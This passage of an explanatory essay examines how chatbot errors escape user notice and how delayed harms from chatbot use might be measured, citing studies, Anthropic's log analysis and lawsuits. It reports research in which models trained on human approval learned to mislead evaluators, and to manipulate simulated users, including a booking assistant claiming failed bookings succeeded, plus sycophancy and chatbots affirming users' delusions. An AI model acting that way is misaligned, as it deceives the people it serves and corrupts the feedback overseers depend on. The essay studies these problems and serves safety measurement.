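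| Invisible | 790 | 711 |
| Total | 1,000 | 732 |

Complaints fall by 90% if they are proportional to the failures that users react to. Total failures fall by only 27%, and 97% of those left are invisible. After a second round at the same rates, complaints would be down 99% and total failures 36%. Someone who tracked only complaints would conclude that the product was nearly perfect.

The gap is smaller if fewer failures are invisible to begin with. With the 50% share from longer conversations, the same effort would leave 500 failures, 90% of them invisible. However, the table optimistically assumes that in mixed cases, fixing the problem the user noticed also removes the one they missed. If each mixed conversation contains one failure of each kind, and engineers fix the noticed and missed failures at separate rates of 90% and 10%, about 805 of the 1,000 conversations would still contain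 a failure.

The 10% is the most questionable number. Visible and invisible failures often have the same cause, so fixing what one person complained about can also help people who noticed nothing. Suppose half of the invisible failures share a cause with a reported one, and engineers fix 90% of these and 10% of the rest. That removes 395 invisible failures and leaves only 416 failures in total, visible and invisible. A developer that wants to know how far it can rely on complaints should therefore find out how many of its unnoticed failures are of a kind that some other user notices. A wrong deadline is probably of that kind, but flattery that everyone enjoys may not be.

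### When approval is the training signal

Fixing only what users notice leaves the other errors in place. Training a model on users' approval could go further and produce more of them. Suppose users approve of every correct answer and of every wrong answer whose error they miss. If q is the share of answers that are correct and m is the share of errors that users miss, then the approval rate is:

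A = q + (1 − q)m

A model can earn more approval by being right more often or by making its errors harder to spot. Which of these adds more approval depends on how good users are at spotting errors. If 80% of answers are correct, and users approve of those answers and of the 90% of errors they miss, approval is 98%. Raising accuracy by one percentage point would then add 0.1 points of approval, while raising the share of missed errors by one point would add 0.2. If users missed only 30% of errors, the same changes would add 0.7 and 0.2 points.

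Training a language model on human approval can make its errors harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models this way without instructing them to mislead. They then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers to questions about long texts and their solutions to programming problems. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points for the texts and 18.3 for the programs. People with more time to check would presumably have missed fewer errors.

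In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Some models learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good ratings. For example, a booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. When only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. An average over all users would barely reveal this behaviour. However, the simulated users were themselves language models, and real people may react differently when they arrive at a restaurant and find they have no booking.

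Later evidence is mixed. When OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings to GPT-4o's training, the model became more sycophantic, much as these experiments would suggest. Cheng and colleagues argue that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasement, and that developers have little reason to prevent this because flattery brings users back. But OpenAI reduced sycophancy in GPT-5 once it measured the problem directly. The failure rate in Potts and Sudhof's rerun also fell by more than three-quarters, according to reviews that did not depend on users' reactions. A fall that large would be surprising if the main effect of training since 2023 had been to hide errors from users.

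None of this isolates the effect of approval, because newer models differ from older ones in size, data and almost everything else. Developers also train them on problems with answers a program can check, where a convincing mistake is not rewarded. The danger is probably greatest for personal advice and other subjects where the user's opinion is nearly the only signal available.

### Finding errors without the user

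An error can be common even if users do not notice it. Developers can measure common errors without waiting for users to notice them by having experts check a random sample of answers. An expert who spent five minutes on each answer could check 1,000 answers about parking law in about 83 hours.

Even readers who are expected to be careful can miss false references, as an audit of medical research shows. The Decoder reports that a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University looked up the references in 2.47 million biomedical papers to find any that cited works that do not exist. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one such reference, according to Fortune (2026). The figure rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The researchers consider language models a likely cause. Authors, reviewers and editors could have checked each of these references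 in about a minute.

Automatic checks, like complaints, remove some kinds of error and leave others, in this case the ones that no program can check. A citation lookup removes invented cases but leaves misread ones, so legal errors could become harder to notice even as their number falls.

Stronger models can review weaker models' responses and find failures such as the roughly 50,000 invisible ones in WildChat. But a developer's newest model may have no stronger reviewer, and its users will have left long before one exists. Users also know things that a reviewer doesn't, which is why the models in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments fixed more problems with the user's complaint than without it. A reviewer has no complaint to work from when the user didn't notice the error.

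Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones, at least in medicine. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models that played patients, the simulated patients got better results than the real people had, and the cases they found hard were only weakly related to the ones people found hard. The researchers learned that people were leaving out symptoms and picking the wrong suggestion only by recruiting real participants and asking them what they had concluded.

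## Harms that appear long after the conversation

Bean and colleagues could ask participants for their conclusions as soon as the chat ended. Many consequences arrive much later, often after the developer has deleted the log. A user may act on one bad answer months after receiving it. Many conversations may together have an effect that none has alone. A change too small to notice in any one person may show up only across a population.

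| Origin | Example | Who sees the harm first | Why that person seldom has the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad answer | A contract clause that fails in a dispute | The other side's lawyer, or a judge | The contract does not show how anyone wrote it |
| One bad answer | A wrong drug dose | A relative or an emergency doctor | The chat is in the patient's private account |
| One bad answer | A security flaw in code | An attacker or a security team | The code survives, but the session that produced it often does not |
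| Many conversations | Dependence or delusion | Family, friends or a psychiatrist | The user may not mention the chats |
| Many conversations | Loss of skill | A teacher or employer | The chats are in the user's account, and they show work getting done |
| A whole population | More late parking appeals | A city clerk | An appeal does not show where its author got the deadline |

In a lawsuit from October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy and died earlier that year, allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to stop taking the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* reports that her daily dose allegedly fell from 400 milligrams to zero, and that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death.

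Sometimes the user discovers the harm. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice made him put off medical care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

Slow harms are harder to find in a log, even a complete one. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. A reviewer who reads one conversation at a time might find nothing wrong in any of them. A psychiatrist sees the harm but not the chats, and *The Parallel Consultation* notes that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they discuss with it.

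Loss of skill may take even longer to appear. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, links overreliance on chatbots to poorer cognitive and academic performance, though this may be because people who struggle with a task rely on chatbots more.

In the population case, two organisations each hold part of the evidence. Suppose a city receives 50,000 parking appeals a year, and the share that arrive late rises from 2.0% to 2.3%. Those 150 extra late appeals are nearly five times the standard deviation expected from chance, so the clerk can tell something has changed. But the clerk does not know which people asked a chatbot, and the chatbot's developer cannot see whether its users missed the deadline.

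### How much is visible after four months

Suppose harms surface an average of 12 months after the conversations that caused them, with exponentially distributed delays. This means that a harm that is still hidden is equally likely to surface in any given month, however old it is. The share that has surfaced after t months is:

F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/12)

Four months after the conversations, the share is 1 − e^(−4/12), or about 28%. It reaches 50% after 8.3 months and 90% after about 28 months. By then the developer may well have replaced the model, so the discovery helps only if the newer model has the same fault.

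The 28% applies to conversations that are all four months old. If a model has been in steady use for four months, most of its conversations are more recent, so only about 15% of the eventual harms from all of them have surfaced.

Delays can also make a model look as if it is improving. Suppose each month's conversations eventually cause 1,000 harms, of which about 632 have surfaced for conversations from a year ago, 283 for those from four months ago, and 80 for those from last month. A plot of these counts by conversation date would show a steep fall in harm, even though each month's eventual total is the same.

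Epidemiologists face the same problem when they count cases of a disease, because reports of recent cases are still on their way. They correct for it by working out from older cases how quickly reports come in. Here is an invented example for chatbot harms, counted at the end of December:

| Conversations held in | Surfaced within 3 months | After 3 to 6 months | After 6 to 9 months | Total so far |
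|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 200 | 160 | 120 | 480 |
| April to June | 220 | 176 | Not yet known | 396 |
| July to September | 150 | Not yet known | Not yet known | 150 |

In the two older groups together, the total after six months was 1.8 times the total after three. In the oldest group, it then grew by another third. If the newest group follows the same pattern, its total after nine months will be:

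150 × 1.8 × 1.33 ≈ 360

The raw totals suggest that harms fell by 69% between the first group and the last. The corrected fall is 25%.

This correction assumes that harms keep surfacing at the same pace. A widely reported lawsuit could change that pace by prompting people to come forward sooner. The table doesn't cover harms that take longer than nine months to surface, which would be 47% of the total if delays followed the exponential pattern above. The method also doesn't account for harms that nobody reports, which are the large majority in drug safety.

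A developer with no older cases to learn from has to guess the average delay, and its estimate of the total number of harms depends heavily on that guess. If 283 harms have surfaced after four months, the eventual total is about 1,000 with an average delay of 12 months and about 1,840 with an average delay of 24 months.

To track these harms better, a developer would need to know when each conversation took place, which model replied, when the damage appeared and when somebody reported it. It would also need the number of conversations in each period to turn counts of harms into rates. The date of the conversation may be the hardest to get, because people forget it and the developer may have deleted the record under its retention rules. A dependence that grew over 200 conversations has no single starting date, and researchers who count from the first conversation would get a longer delay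 than those who count from the start of heavy use.

### Harm or coincidence

When a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, many of them will suffer something terrible soon after talking to it, whether or not it contributed. If 25 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic illness each year, 800 million users would include 200,000 new cases a year even if the chatbot had no effect.

Now suppose the chatbot raises the risk by 5%. It would cause 10,000 additional illnesses a year, but only about one in 21 of the users who became ill would have become ill because of it. Their transcripts might look much like the other users' transcripts, because someone who is becoming psychotic for another reason may also express delusions to a chatbot.

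Individual cases can still show how a chatbot might contribute to harm. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose clinicians thought the chatbot was one of several factors in the illness but not its main cause. The paper calls for long-term population studies to measure how common such harms are.

To estimate the size of an effect, researchers need a comparison group that shows what would have happened without the chatbot. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting a 5% rise in an outcome that affects 25 in 100,000 people a year would take about 26 million people in each group, followed for a year. The groups must also be alike in other respects. If lonely people are more likely to talk to chatbots, users will be lonelier than non-users even if the chatbots help them.

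### Four weeks of ChatGPT

Random assignment makes groups comparable, and it requires fewer people when the outcome is common, such as loneliness. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Seven of the researchers worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI.

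The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

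On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. When time spent was held equal, people in both voice conditions were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. People who discussed personal topics were a little lonelier and a little less dependent than those who chose their topics freely. These effects were all small.

The most quoted result is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less, even after adjusting for their starting scores. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use. Average use ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes a day, and participants whose month was going badly may have chosen to talk more. The random assignment therefore provides evidence about the effects of voice and topic, but not about whether heavy use causes loneliness.

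Fang and colleagues also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the average changes could be due to holidays or the season. They acknowledge that four weeks may be too short to detect longer-term effects, and that fixed topics and modes differ from normal use.

### Longer exposure and longer follow-up

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to having an unexposed group. The researchers adjusted the internal activations of a Llama model to make it act more or less eager for a relationship with the user. In one trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of the model every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people talked to it once and answered questions a month later.

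Four weeks of conversations did not discernibly improve participants' psychosocial health. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking ones. But most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access.

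A developer that collected ratings only after the first session would have overestimated how much people would like the warmer model a month later and missed the growing attachment. But attachment is not necessarily harmful, and a month is too short to tell what it leads to. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

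*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest of these studies, did not randomly assign participants. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot characters, then surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. People who had used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so. Those who were more engaged at follow-up spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being.

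Zhang and colleagues found a very weak indirect link between early chatbot use and later well-being, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations for each standard deviation of early use, and no significant direct link. They measured continued use, time with other people and later well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the results don't show whether the chatbots displaced friends or people who had lost touch with friends turned to the chatbots.

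### Looking for early signs in Claude's logs

Developers have far more conversations than any of these studies had participants, so they could look for signs that come before a harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tried this in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), using Clio to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They studied "disempowerment", by which they mean a user ending up with false beliefs, judgements that do not reflect the user's own values, or actions that go against those values.

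A small model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Because what a user values is rarely clear from a log, the ratings mostly concern the potential for disempowerment. In one group of conversations, for example, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on when to send them, and users returned for the next one.

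About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. In these, the model usually agreed with something the user already believed, such as that relatives and intelligence services were conspiring against them. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

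Some conversations contained signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had acted against their values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would amount to about 48,000 and 18,000 cases a day.

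Thumbs ratings are a poor warning of such harm, as a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations shows. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had adopted a false belief. The share was below average when the log showed distorted actions or value judgements, and users often expressed regret in those conversations. Ratings therefore tended to fall only when users already knew something had gone wrong.

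The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The researchers used rated conversations because Anthropic does not keep ordinary ones long enough for this comparison. They could not tell whether the share rose because the model had changed, users had become more open, or different people had started leaving ratings.

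The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a classifier that always answered "mild" would meet it in every case except those the human rated "severe".

Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied conversations one at a time and did not follow the users. If someone realised in March that she had ended a good relationship on Claude's advice in December, her regret would not appear in the December log. The researchers therefore regard their figures for actual disempowerment as probably a lower bound. Their figures for potential disempowerment could be too high, because some people who ask a chatbot to write their messages may be happy with the results. To find out whether the flags predict harm, a developer would have to ask flagged users and similar unflagged ones how they were doing some months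 later.

### What families found

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents looked through his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August they sued OpenAI in San Francisco (*Raine v. OpenAI*).

Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. It also alleges that the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. If this is right, the system detected the danger about eight months before the lawsuit.

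In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, that he had suicidal thoughts long before using it, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use by getting around the safeguards. It also said the complaint quoted the chats selectively. On the day the Raines sued, however, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and a week later it had announced parental controls.

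If the complaint describes the flags correctly, they are evidence of what OpenAI could have known, but they do not show whether ChatGPT caused the death. The court would have to decide that from the conversations and the rest of his history.

Other plaintiffs have made similar allegations. A mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

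*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints against the company on October 13 and 14. Eight came from state attorneys general, who allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. The harms they cite include encouragement of delusions, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. Florida sued in June, so nine states are now pursuing similar claims in their own courts. Many of the earlier private suits are proceeding together in California, where Tech Justice Law expects its new cases to join them.

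Courts have a great advantage over the other routes because they can order a company to hand over logs and internal records. But a case gets that far only if someone suspects the chatbot, can get into the account, finds that the conversations still exist and persuades a lawyer to take the case. Families are much more likely to do all this after a death than after a lost friendship or a failed exam. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor guide to how common delayed harms are, or which kinds are most common.

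### Ways to follow people for longer

The cheapest remedy is a follow-up survey. Six months after a conversation, a developer could ask a random sample of users whether they had acted on the advice and what had happened. Many would not reply, and those who had died could not. Zhang and colleagues got no answer from 743 of their 1,182 participants. If 88 of the remaining 439 had said they were worse off, the true share of all participants could have been anywhere from 7% to 70%, depending on what had happened to the other 743. The developer would also have to keep a record linking each person to a conversation for six months, though many users expect it to delete their chats within 30 days.

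Health records can reveal harm without relying on users to answer follow-up questions. Aarhus University's *New research* describes how researchers in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often worsened delusions. Another 32 appeared to use chatbots in ways that might help them, such as to understand their symptoms.

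Searching existing notes takes few resources, but clinicians had not routinely asked about chatbots, so the 38 cases do not show how often such cases occur. The growing number of such notes may partly reflect greater awareness among staff. The researchers did not have the chats, and they say the study does not establish cause. Linking the notes to a developer's logs would supply the chats, but it would also combine two highly private records about the same person. Even without the chats, the researchers could not describe the 38 cases in detail because readers might have identified the patients.

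A registry would let doctors and families send suspected cases of delayed harm to one place. It would cost relatively little to run and could reveal a rare pattern that no single hospital would notice, but it would have the usual weaknesses of voluntary reports. A useful entry would also need the transcript, which may contain secrets about the patient's relatives as well as the patient.

Long-term cohort studies provide the missing comparison by following both users and non-users. Following 100,000 people for five years, half of them heavy users, would cost $100 million at $200 per person per year. At 25 new psychotic illnesses per 100,000 people a year, the study would record about 125 cases, too few to reliably detect an increase in risk smaller than roughly 60%. For common outcomes such as loneliness or lost skills, a few thousand people might be enough. In either case, researchers would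 hold years of chats and personal histories, and people who agree to that may not be typical users.

Combining random assignment with existing records would avoid some of these costs. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment with 179 physicians and about 17,700 patient visits, in which only some patients got access to a medical chatbot. The researchers then used care data to see whether access still made a difference after the experiment ended.

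The developer of a public chatbot cannot stop a comparison group from using a rival's product. It could randomly give some users a new feature, such as a reminder to take breaks, and follow both groups with their consent, but it could not ethically withhold from some users a safeguard that it already believes prevents suicides.
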